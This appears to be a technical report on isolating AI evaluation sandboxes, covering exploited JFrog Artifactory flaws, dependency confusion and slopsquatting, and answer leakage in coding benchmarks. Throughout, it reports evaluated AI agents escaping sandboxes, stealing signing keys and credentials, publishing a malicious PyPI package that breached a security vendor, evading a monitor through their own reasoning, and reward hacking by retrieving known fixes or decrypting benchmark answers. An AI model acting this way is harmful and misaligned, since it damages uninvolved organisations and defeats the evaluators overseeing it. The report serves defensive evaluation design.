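OpenAI reported the first administrator flaw to JFrog on July 6. On July 27, JFrog published 13 advisories, with fixes for the current branch in version 7.161.15. Two of the advisories match OpenAI's descriptions of how agents obtained administrator access on June 26 and the signing key on July 13. JFrog did not disclose CVE-2026-66384, the flaw behind the image substitution, until August 12. It fixed that flaw in version 7.161.16, so a company that had installed only the July fixes was still exposed.

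JFrog rated this flaw as medium severity. *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), a page from the security monitoring company Intruder, gives it a score of 5.3 out of 10. The flaw has a high impact on data integrity but none on secrecy or availability, and the score is lower partly because an attacker needs an account. That requirement offers little protection when the operator gives agents an account to install packages. An evaluation team that patched only high and critical flaws would have left its benchmark images open to substitution.

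JFrog published 43 Artifactory advisories between July 27 and August 28, compared with 20 in the previous four and a half years. It doesn't say how many came from OpenAI. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and notes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. If this refers to the break-in that OpenAI discovered on July 5, the example undercuts the argument, because agents reached the internet again on July 8 through a different flaw that nobody had reported yet.

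Another of JFrog's lessons is more useful for isolation. JFrog observes that the agents had used a leftover upload credential as a shared memory, and advises operators to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access.

JFrog also warned in July that attackers could combine several flaws if a store had anonymous access switched on. This setting, which is off by default, lets people use the store without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a July flaw that let a user make the store contact any outside address and read the reply. With anonymous access on, the user didn't need an account. JFrog gave similar advice about a cache-poisoning flaw in 2024, recommending that customers turn anonymous access off or at least remove the anonymous account's permission to trigger fetches. In OpenAI's store, agents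 needed no login to create the July message board or to read the leftover keys.

Turning anonymous access off wasn't always enough. Some versions could still hand out a token for the anonymous user when the setting was off. This flaw, CVE-2026-42018, is one of four that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has listed as exploited:

| Flaw | Published | JFrog's rating | What it allowed | CISA listed it |
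|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-66384 | August 12 | Medium | Writing outside the intended place in the image cache | August 27 |
| CVE-2026-82329 | August 28 | Critical | Becoming an administrator without logging in | September 2 |
| CVE-2026-42016 | July 27 | High | Gaining privileges because the store didn't check a token's scope | September 11 |
| CVE-2026-42018 | August 12 | High | Obtaining an anonymous-user token with anonymous access off | September 11 |

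The last three listing dates come from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). The first listing may reflect OpenAI's incident, since its agents had exploited that flaw in July.

CVE-2026-82329 is the most serious. It works under the default configuration and requires only network access to the store. *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that attacks began within days of the flaw's disclosure. According to Forkast, JFrog's chief technology officer said it was unrelated to the flaws in the OpenAI incident. But an agent in a sandbox would be well placed to exploit it, because a sandbox that installs packages has network access to the store by design. Removing the shared credential, as OpenAI did in July, would not have helped, since the flaw needs no credential.

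JFrog fixed its cloud service, but companies that host their own copy, as OpenAI did, have to install the updates themselves. On September 14, *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* (Smith, 2026) described attacks on three flaws that had been patched for weeks, and cited the security company Wiz, which said patching was slow. Later that month, *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) reported that attackers had taken over the store of OpenInfra Europe, an open-source infrastructure organisation. As of late November, the newest advisory JFrog listed was the one for CVE-2026-82329, so a self-hosted store on the current branch needs at least version 7.161.20.

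### Which control would have stopped which failure

In the table below, "separate keys" means each environment or group of runs has its own store with its own token-signing key, so a token made for one store doesn't work on another.

| Failure | Pinning by digest | Signature checks on images | Separate keys | Regular wiping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False image under a trusted name, July 9 | Stops the launcher from running it, if the list is out of the agents' reach | Same, if the designers' keys are out of reach | No effect | Removes it until an agent puts it back |
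| Theft of the signing key, July 13 | No effect | No effect | Limits the stolen key to one store | No effect |
| Use of the leftover key, July 19 | No effect | No effect | Stops it, if the later run has a different store | Stops it, if done in time and with a new signing key |
| Takeover through CVE-2026-82329 | Protects launchers that pin | Protects launchers that check | Limits the takeover to one store | No lasting effect while the flaw remains |

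Wiping the cache does little against agents that are still running. Wijk and colleagues describe a case in which an altered target image disappeared from OpenAI's cache while the agent responsible for it was unresponsive. Another agent announced a countdown, received no objection and uploaded its own copy.

Wiping is more useful between runs, depending on how often the operator does it. If agents left the key material on July 13, it lay in the cache for about six days before others used it. For a store wiped every *T* days, at times unrelated to what the agents do, the chance that a wipe falls within those six days is

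min(1, 6/*T*).

A daily wipe would certainly have removed the material in time. A weekly wipe would have had an 86% chance of doing so, and a wipe every 30 days would have had a 20% chance.

Deleting the files would not have been enough. OpenAI found that agents had also copied a signing key to an outside site, and on July 9 the agents had obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Only replacing the signing key makes all the copies and tokens useless, so a wipe should always include this step.

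Pinning would not have stopped the July 13 attack, because the agents themselves asked the store to fetch the harmful Ruby package. The store would have had to refuse the request, for example by fetching only packages whose digests were on an approved list that the agents couldn't change.

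## An evaluation agent's package on the public Python registry

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published a malicious package on the real PyPI during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in the package store to get onto the internet, but Mythos 5's test environment had internet access by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was public for roughly an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner.

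### A package nobody had published

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a secret string. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. The prompt described it as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open, and neither noticed.

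By its 30th action, the model had reached the real internet using credentials it found inside the exercise. It also found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. Anyone who registered the package's name could run code on the computer of any employee who followed the instructions, and before its 70th action the model had decided to do this.

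Getting a PyPI account took most of the session. The model needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number. It tried to pay for a number by looking for cryptocurrency and trying credentials for payment processors, but failed. It then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, and published the package at around action 1,400 of 1,881. When a security vendor's scanner installed the package, the hidden code sent the vendor's credentials to a collection point the model had set up. The model used them to enter the vendor's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

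Public records support most of this account. Following a tip, Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, identified the package as `mlflow-ui`, which resembles the name of mlflow, a popular machine learning tool. PyPI's change log shows that an account called skydev-mirror-7719 created it on July 18 and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Download statistics show that pip, the standard Python installer, fetched it 19 times that day. That is compatible with 15 systems, since the model published three versions and a system can download a package more than once. In September, Anthropic said the package was online for about 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour, which fits the log better.

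Anthropic says PyPI's automatic systems removed the package. Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an Austrian news report, credits a security expert in Vienna with discovering malware from an Anthropic model. The malware was apparently this package. Both accounts could be right if the expert's warning triggered the quarantine.

### What Anthropic searched and what it missed

Anthropic found the incident only because OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted it to check its own tests. It used AI agents to search 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Within two days it found three incidents, involving six runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

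Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the chance that a connected model attacks someone, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of those runs actually had a connection. The search also missed some connected runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and brought the total to seven runs.

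It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How it ended |
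|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It disabled its own target by accident, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's details | Its token budget ran out |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't get the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and, in at least one run, altered records | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
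| Mythos 5 | The instructions named a package that nobody had registered | Published malware and entered a vendor's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Two of these incidents began with a name that the designers had invented for a fictional scenario. One name was also a real company's web address, and the other was an unclaimed package name on PyPI. In two other incidents, the model had lost its target. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending an impossible task. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of losing its target, so a reliable way to give up might have prevented that attack.

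An AI model's actions similarly reached outside the test environment in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

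### Could the model's judgement have served as a barrier?

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude had believed everything was simulated. Mythos 5 did consider that it might be on the real internet, and reasoned that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the certificates on its connections. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claim about what the model had believed.

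One reason was a test in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each of the run's outputs on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted them that way in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that the systems might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the evidence, but it went on acting outside its sandbox about 45% of the time either way. An explicit statement that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading to PyPI by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it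 was the latest message, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The percentages may not hold for a fresh run, because these replays start from a transcript in which the model is already far into the run, and another model supplies some of the replies. Even so, they give little reason to rely on a model to notice that an isolation barrier has failed.

Monitoring had a related weakness. When Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the activity as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

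### How an installer chooses between two indexes

The danger of unclaimed names on public registries was well known by then. In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan described finding the names of companies' internal packages in code that had become public. Many were free on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the Ruby registry), so he registered them and uploaded packages that reported which machine had installed them. The packages ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, which had allowed such testing through reward programmes or private agreements. Birsan had discovered what is called dependency confusion, in which a package manager can silently replace an internal package with a public one of the same name (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

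It works because of how installers combine indexes, the lists of available packages that each registry or store provides. Suppose a company keeps version 1.4 of an internal package, sheetcore (an invented name), in its own index, and configures pip to search PyPI as well. An outsider then publishes sheetcore 99.0 on PyPI. Pip has no order of preference among indexes. It pools the versions that satisfy the request and normally takes the highest:

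max(*V*_internal ∪ *V*_public) = max{1.4, 99.0} = 99.0,

where each *V* is the set of suitable versions in that index. The company gets the outsider's package, and the installation looks normal.

With strict index priority, the installer checks the internal index first and ignores PyPI if the name is there, so it installs version 1.4. The newer installer uv does this by default. If a mirror merges both sources into one list, the installer can't distinguish them, so the operator has to set the priority on the mirror.

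The best-known case in machine learning came in December 2022. PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks, published its nightly test builds and a dependency called torchtriton through its own package index. The name torchtriton was unregistered on PyPI until someone uploaded a malicious package under it. Between December 25 and 30, people who installed the nightly Linux build with pip received the malicious version. The package collected files when a program loaded it, including SSH keys used to log in to other machines. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI under the new name.

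In both cases, the code sent its data out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. A sandbox that blocked web traffic but let DNS lookups reach outside servers would still have leaked the data.

Strict priority would have protected PyTorch's users if they had ranked its index first, but it would not have blocked `mlflow-ui`. The fictional company had no internal package of that name, so an installer would have moved on to the public index, and the company's instructions sent employees to PyPI. The case therefore isn't dependency confusion in the strict sense and is closer to an attack that depends on package names invented by language models.

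### Package names that language models invent

Models sometimes write code that tries to install nonexistent packages. An attacker can collect the names of these packages, register one and wait for someone to run the code. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term coined by Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

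Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure on a large scale how often models invent package names, in *We Have a Package for You!* They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024, then checked the package names against lists of real ones. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% from open models. The samples contained 205,474 distinct invented names, 81% of which each came from only one model. *Importing Phantoms*, also from 2025, found comparable rates, according to Churilov.

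Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Across 199,840 answers, invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of each model's package references. The lowest rate, 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, is almost the same as the best in the 2024 study, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo. The improvement was among open models, with DeepSeek V3.2 performing about as well as the commercial models at 4.8%. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one of them.

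These rates depend on what counts as invented. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher figures, mainly because they included correct import statements for packages whose import name differs from the package name. The latest version checks the live registries and counts a name only if no package held it when the model wrote it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a study of coding models that run on a user's own computer, used a broader definition. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Churilov's count excludes such names, but they may be harder to guard against because checking that a package exists doesn't catch them.

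An invented name is harmless until someone registers it, because the installer returns an error. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's data, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov accidentally left the list of shared names public for six months and found no sign that this attracted registrations, but the test was small and could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

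In Churilov's study, about 2.7% of answers contained an invented package name, and about 1.1% of the invented names were later registered. If those names come up as often as the rest, about 3 in 10,000 answers would lead to a package that someone registered after a model had made up its name. As a rough estimate, a platform with 3 million sandboxes a day, like DeepSeek's, would make nearly 900 such installations a day if each sandbox acted on one answer. Churilov didn't test agents, and an agent that looks up a package before installing it would avoid some of these installations. Most would probably be harmless, but a shared pull-through cache would keep the package for any later run that makes the same mistake.

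### From the evaluation to other people's systems

Birsan's packages, the false torchtriton and slopsquatting all bring outside code into a private environment. In Anthropic's case, code from the private environment ran on other organisations' systems. A company usually isolates an evaluation to protect its own network, and Anthropic's sensitive systems were separate and unharmed, but the people who needed protection had nothing to do with the test. Checks on incoming packages, such as scanning, digests and signatures, wouldn't have helped them, because the agent sent the malicious package out.

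Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to look for malware. If so, the vendor that lost its credentials made much the same mistake as OpenAI did with its shared credential. The vendor's scanner was supposed to contain hostile code, but the code could read a credential that gave access to a live database.

The stolen credentials also came back to the model during its run, so the transcript of a fictional exercise contained a real company's secrets. Anthropic had to redact the transcript before publishing it.

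### Testing the remedies

| Remedy | Public copy of an internal name | Name invented by a model | Package published by an evaluation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving the name | Works for names the company remembers to reserve | Works only for names someone has predicted | Blocks that name, but the agent can choose another |
| Strict index priority | Works if the internal index holds the name | No effect | No effect |
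| Simulated registry in the evaluation | Prevents it if sandboxes have no other source | Same | Keeps the package inside, if the real registry is out of reach |
| Blocked outbound access | Keeps stolen data in, but a mirror may still bring the package in | Same | Stops publication, if the block covers every machine in the exercise |

Reserving a name takes almost no effort. If Irregular had registered `mlflow-ui` before the test, Mythos 5 couldn't have uploaded a package under that name. But the model was already working on a second package when its session ended, and a designer can't reserve every name an agent might try. Registries can prohibit names in bulk. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of invented names, PyPI's existing rules blocked most of them but left 41 open to registration.

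A simulated registry suits this exercise better than the real PyPI. Anthropic thinks it plausible, but isn't sure, that publishing the package was the intended solution. If it was, the exercise needed something to act as PyPI, and the model found only the real one. A private registry that accepts uploads, with a simulated employee who installs from it, would let the model demonstrate the same skill without reaching anyone outside the exercise. Each run needs its own copy, or the registry could become another message board like the ones in OpenAI's store.

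In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A test with a simulated registry can therefore show that a model is able to publish malware, but it is less informative about whether the model would do so on the real PyPI.

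Blocking outbound access is the most direct remedy, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents. Everyone involved had assumed the block was in place, so Anthropic's new rules for evaluators require a check before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Besides checking the agent's own container, an operator has to test the connection from every machine the agent might take over, and with every credential it might find there. The internal research model had no direct internet access but reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack.

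### A truthful record of a hostile author

Provenance helps a user decide whether to trust a package when there is something to compare it with. If tabfix has always come from one source repository and a new release comes from somewhere else, the installer can refuse it. A new package has no history to check against. Mythos 5 could have built `mlflow-ui` openly from its own repository and attached a signed record naming the repository, the build service and the skydev-mirror-7719 account. The record would have been true and its signature would have passed, but it would have told the user only who published the package, not what the publisher intended.

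This gap matters because most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, according to PyPI's (2026) incident report on two hijacked projects. Those attacks were unusual because they added malware to existing packages. A fake torchtriton could also have had accurate provenance. To reject it, an installer would have needed a rule that only PyTorch's developers may supply that name.

Users can instead wait before installing a new package. A rule against installing anything less than a day old would have protected ordinary users from `mlflow-ui`, which PyPI quarantined within 18 minutes. `torchtriton` stayed up for about five days, so it would have required a delay closer to a week. Waiting works only if someone else examines the package in the meantime, and the scanners that do this have to run it while it is new.

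## Benchmark answers that reach the agent through packages and version histories

In many coding benchmarks, an agent has to fix a bug that a project's developers fixed years ago. Later releases of the project contain the fix, so an agent that installs one can copy the answer from a genuine package.

### Finding an answer and remembering one

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, calls this solution contamination. CAISI defines it as solving a task with information that the evaluator didn't intend the agent to have and that the agent wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. For example, a developer repairing a new bug can't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet.

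Training-data contamination is a different problem, in which the benchmark's answers were in the model's training data and the model may have memorised them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that a model doesn't need to memorise a solution if the environment reveals it. A benchmark written after the model's release can therefore still suffer from solution contamination. But an offline sandbox doesn't stop a model from using an answer it memorised during training.

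SWE-bench Verified has had both problems. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) found that two Claude models were far better at locating the files to edit in its tasks than in those of other benchmarks, which suggests that the models remembered the tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says the company stopped reporting scores because models had been exposed to the benchmark during training, and recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for now. But SWE-bench Pro's official containers can include later changes to each project, so developers who switched may have reduced contamination from training but not from the containers.

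### CAISI's search of its own records

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described an AI tool that searches transcripts of the centre's past evaluations for cheating. Human reviewers confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI gave agents internet access so they could install dependencies. OpenAI's o3 used this access to read newer versions of the libraries it was supposed to repair, and solved two of 498 tasks that way. It sometimes got the newer code from GitHub and sometimes installed the latest release with pip and read the source. None of the other four models did this successfully, so the total was two cases in about 2,490 runs, or 0.1%. In other attempts, o3 tried to run the tests against a newer installed copy instead of the code it was meant to fix, but this never worked.

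On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, agents found published walkthroughs or the flags themselves. GPT-5 did this three times and o3 once, in 0.3% of the logs. CAISI also found that someone had accidentally left a solution string in a configuration file that agents could read.

These percentages are lower bounds because the tool can miss cases, but they were high enough for CAISI to change its rules. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding evaluations now run fully offline, while cybersecurity evaluations still allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. Answers could therefore still leak in tasks about known flaws, since an agent could install a program's repaired release and compare it with the vulnerable one.

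### Later fixes in the SWE-bench images

Most software projects track changes with git, which stores each change as a commit. The container image for a SWE-bench task holds a project as it stood before its developers fixed a bug. Many images also held later commits, including the fix, and an agent could read them with ordinary git commands.

Users of the benchmark noticed this flaw in 2025. They could investigate past results because the SWE-bench project publishes the transcripts behind its leaderboard. The maintainers had believed that their code already hid later commits. The maintainers said the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but they had done only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old transcripts, so there is no reliable total. CAISI searched its own logs and found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had viewed some later commits but never the fix for the task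 it was working on.

According to Jain in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the maintainers then removed later history from the images and cleaned them further in early 2026. Copies of the old images stayed in use elsewhere, including at Jain's company, Cursor, which makes a coding tool. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the image-building code it used for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of 300 tasks, cleaned only Python projects. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (May 2026) found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used could leak answers through git history or web search. Training environments had the same flaw. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that tended to look up future commits when its developers trained it on uncleaned images.

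Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful runs, the model retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the bundled git history in 9%. The table shows how far scores fell after evaluators closed these routes. The first two rows come from *Claw-SWE-Bench* and the others from Jain.

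| Benchmark | Model | What the evaluators closed | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.7 | Later git history | 8.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | Later git history | 5.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | Git history and most internet access | 9.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | Git history and most internet access | Under 1 point |
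| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | Git history and most internet access | 14.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | Git history and most internet access | 20.7 points |

The gap between CAISI's 0.1% and Jain's 63% partly reflects different benchmarks and ways of counting, but the models also changed. Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in the strict setup as in the ordinary one, while Opus 4.8 scored 14 points lower. This difference can distort comparisons between model generations. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.7 by 6.4 points in the ordinary setup (both at maximum effort) but by only 1.6 points in the strict one, so three-quarters of the apparent improvement disappeared.

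A model that retrieves an answer might also have been able to find it unaided. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro in the ordinary setup, so if 63% of its successes were retrieved fixes, it retrieved fixes for about 55 of every 100 tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points in Jain's strict setup, which suggests that it could solve most of those tasks itself. The true fall might be larger, though, because the strict setup still let agents install dependencies from approved package registries. An agent could still get the answer if a registry offered the repaired release.

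Removing all history, as Jain did, also removes information that real developers use. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched past commits for the cause of a bug, as developers normally do, and found the later fix. *SWE-Time* (2026) therefore keeps the history up to a cutoff date for each task and hides the rest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar arrangement, with no network access and no commits from after the original issue.

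### A mirror frozen at the task's date

The same cutoff can apply to packages. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists package archives among the places where coding agents look up fixes, and the DeepSeek agents described earlier installed newer releases to find them.

Suppose an agent's task is to repair rowmerge, an invented library that loses the last row of a table if that row is blank. A user reported the bug on March 20, when the newest release was 2.2, and the developers fixed it in release 2.3. The sandbox has a package mirror so that the agent can install a testing tool. But the agent also downloads rowmerge 2.3 from the mirror, opens the file that merges rows and copies the corrected function into its own version, which then passes all the tests.

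A mirror frozen at the task's date, *T*, offers only

{*f* : *u*(*f*) ≤ *T*},

where *u*(*f*) is the time at which the publisher uploaded file *f*. With *T* set to the end of March 20, the agent sees this:

| File | Uploaded | Contains the fix | Frozen mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| rowmerge 2.2 | March 3 | No | Serves it |
| rowmerge 2.3 | April 10 | Yes | Hides it |
| rowmerge 2.2, built for a newer version of Python | May 15 | No | Hides it |
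| rowmerge 2.4 | June 2 | Yes | Hides it |

If the agent asks for the newest rowmerge now, it gets release 2.2, which still has the bug.

The mirror has to enforce the cutoff date. *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip* (Choy, 2026) explains that installers have their own date filters, but in a sandbox the agent runs the installer and can choose not to use them. Even a filter on the server can be easy to change. *pypi-timemachine*, which serves a date-filtered view of PyPI, can read the cutoff from the web address of each request, so an agent might get a later view by editing the address unless the operator prevents it.

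Hiding a release from the index may also leave its file available to download. Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies*, built a date-filtered mirror for PHP packages. Their containers got all package records from the mirror but downloaded the archives from the original hosting sites. This was enough for their aim of rebuilding old software, but an agent looking for rowmerge 2.3 could try the hosting site directly.

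Freezing the mirror doesn't remove answers already in the image either. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied solutions from build leftovers and from parallel copies of the source code. Its developers then removed both, along with installed copies of the project. Jain describes an agent that couldn't reproduce a bug in the tool jq because the image included a version of jq that already had the fix. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it. *PROBE* (2026) guards against this by replacing every package released after the task's date with the last release before that date.

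### What freezing breaks

Freezing a package mirror can make old projects work better. Mahmud and colleagues tested 3,660 PHP releases with two sets of dependencies. With versions available on the project's release date, 54.9% passed their tests, compared with 47.8% when the installer could choose any version. When the researchers moved the projects to a newer version of PHP, the projects that failed under the two approaches overlapped by only 58.5%. Freezing the mirror can therefore change what a benchmark measures, so an evaluator can't assume that scores from before and after the freeze are comparable.

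Missing files cause more practical trouble. Of the 4,868 releases that Mahmud and colleagues first selected, 170 relied on repositories that their mirror couldn't serve, nor could it recover deleted versions. A date filter also hides harmless late uploads, such as the May build of rowmerge 2.2. A sandbox with the newer Python would then have to build rowmerge from source, which can fail if the sandbox lacks the right compiler.

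Keeping every old file is expensive. In a discussion of *PEP 833*, a proposal about the format of Python's package index, one operator explains that a complete PyPI mirror became too costly when AI projects began uploading huge nightly builds and the mirror grew at least tenfold within months. StableBuild's *PyPI mirror* describes a commercial alternative that stores a daily copy of the index and saves files that publishers delete.

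Security updates present a harder conflict, because a sandbox frozen in March still has the flaws that developers fixed in April. Some tasks require the agent to install the update. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) contains 307 tasks in which an agent must upgrade a vulnerable dependency without breaking the project. In production data from the security company Snyk, 94% of vulnerability findings have a known fixed version. A mirror frozen at the date of the vulnerable code would lack many of these fixed versions, making the tasks impossible. Since impossible tasks helped start the message boards at OpenAI, an evaluator should check that every task is still solvable after the freeze.

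### The reference copy behind a test service

Some tasks require a running copy of the answer that the agent can query. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and compare its outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the hidden copy was stored, and used the flaw to access the program itself. It then submitted an exact copy and received a positive reward, which reinforced the method.

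Here the designers had kept the answer out of the agent's sandbox, but the testing service connected the sandbox to the environment that held it. Freezing a mirror or deleting git history would have made no difference. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained to work in teams, describes a stricter arrangement in which reference answers stay on a separate server and hidden tests enter the sandbox only when the agent submits its work. Its developers considered running submissions on that server, where agents couldn't tamper with the grading, but rejected the idea because it would have put agent-controlled code next to the answers.

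This arrangement didn't remove every leak. During training, the developers made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. In one public set of tasks, the feedback to the agent included the names of hidden tests, and in another, a git branch inside the sandbox contained reference solutions.

OpenAI found that cheating like the copied library became more common over the training runs before the Hugging Face incident. Most of the cheating it found was more mundane, with agents taking answers from public websites or version histories.

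### From benchmarks into training data

Answers can also pass from evaluations into training data. Developers collect training data from public code and web pages, which include benchmark tasks, solutions and transcripts of agents solving them. A company could also introduce answers by training on old evaluation transcripts from its own artifact store. A model trained on any of this material might later recall an answer, even in a perfectly isolated sandbox.

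*AgentSeal*, an audit published on Hugging Face's forum, checked all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks for public copies. It found signs of copies for 234 tasks and exact content overlap for 12. The dates of the copies are unknown, so they show that a developer could have collected the material, but not that any model learned from it.

A canary string is a unique piece of random text that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that AI developers can find those files and exclude them from training. It works only if copies keep the string and developers filter for it. It offers little protection for a benchmark like SWE-bench Pro, because the answers come from public projects. The developers of rowmerge, for example, would have published their fix before anyone turned it into a task, so their files would not contain the string.

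A canary string also doesn't stop an agent from finding answers during a test. BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, encrypts its published questions and answers with the canary string as the key. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* recounts how Anthropic's model obtained the file, decrypted all 1,266 entries and looked up its question. Anthropic corrected the score and blocked search results that mentioned the benchmark's name.

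A developer can make an exclusion list with the digest of each solution file and drop every training file that matches. This reliably removes exact copies but misses altered ones. Adding one comment to the corrected rowmerge file changes its digest, and release 2.4 and any transcript that quotes the fix have different digests too. Computing digests of short overlapping passages would find more copies but would also discard some ordinary code that happens to match. A mirror that blocks files by digest has the same problem, so a date cutoff or a list of approved packages is safer.

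Access controls are more effective because they keep the answer from spreading. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solution write-ups only on request, and it uses some private tasks itself. Cursor prefers tests built from code that was never public. Restricting the sandbox's network access helps during the test. CAISI reports that performance fell by about 15% after Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks.

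However, secrecy makes outside checking harder. People could assess the SWE-bench leak because its transcripts were public. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the others private. Access controls also depend on how secure the answers' storage is. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to obtain private CyberGym material.

### What a record of the files can reveal

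Good provenance records would have made the SWE-bench leak easier to find and clean up. If each image's record had dated its commits and packages, a program could have flagged everything newer than the task. *FrogNano* (2026), which gives rules for judging whether an agent looked at past or future code, treats a commit date earlier than the task's starting point as the strongest sign of legitimate use. If evaluators had recorded the image digest for every run, they could also have identified the scores that came from uncleaned images, including the images Cursor had copied before the repair.

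But even a complete record doesn't show whether a file gives away the answer. It would have listed the Cybench configuration file correctly, with a date that raised no suspicion, since the file was part of the original task. Searching the image for text from the reference solution would probably have found that flag, but it may miss a solution that someone has rewritten or compiled into a program.

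Someone therefore has to examine what agents do with the files. Giving CAISI's transcript reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable, because they could then recognise a different route to the same result. This means the review system must hold the answers too, so it needs to be somewhere the agents can't reach.

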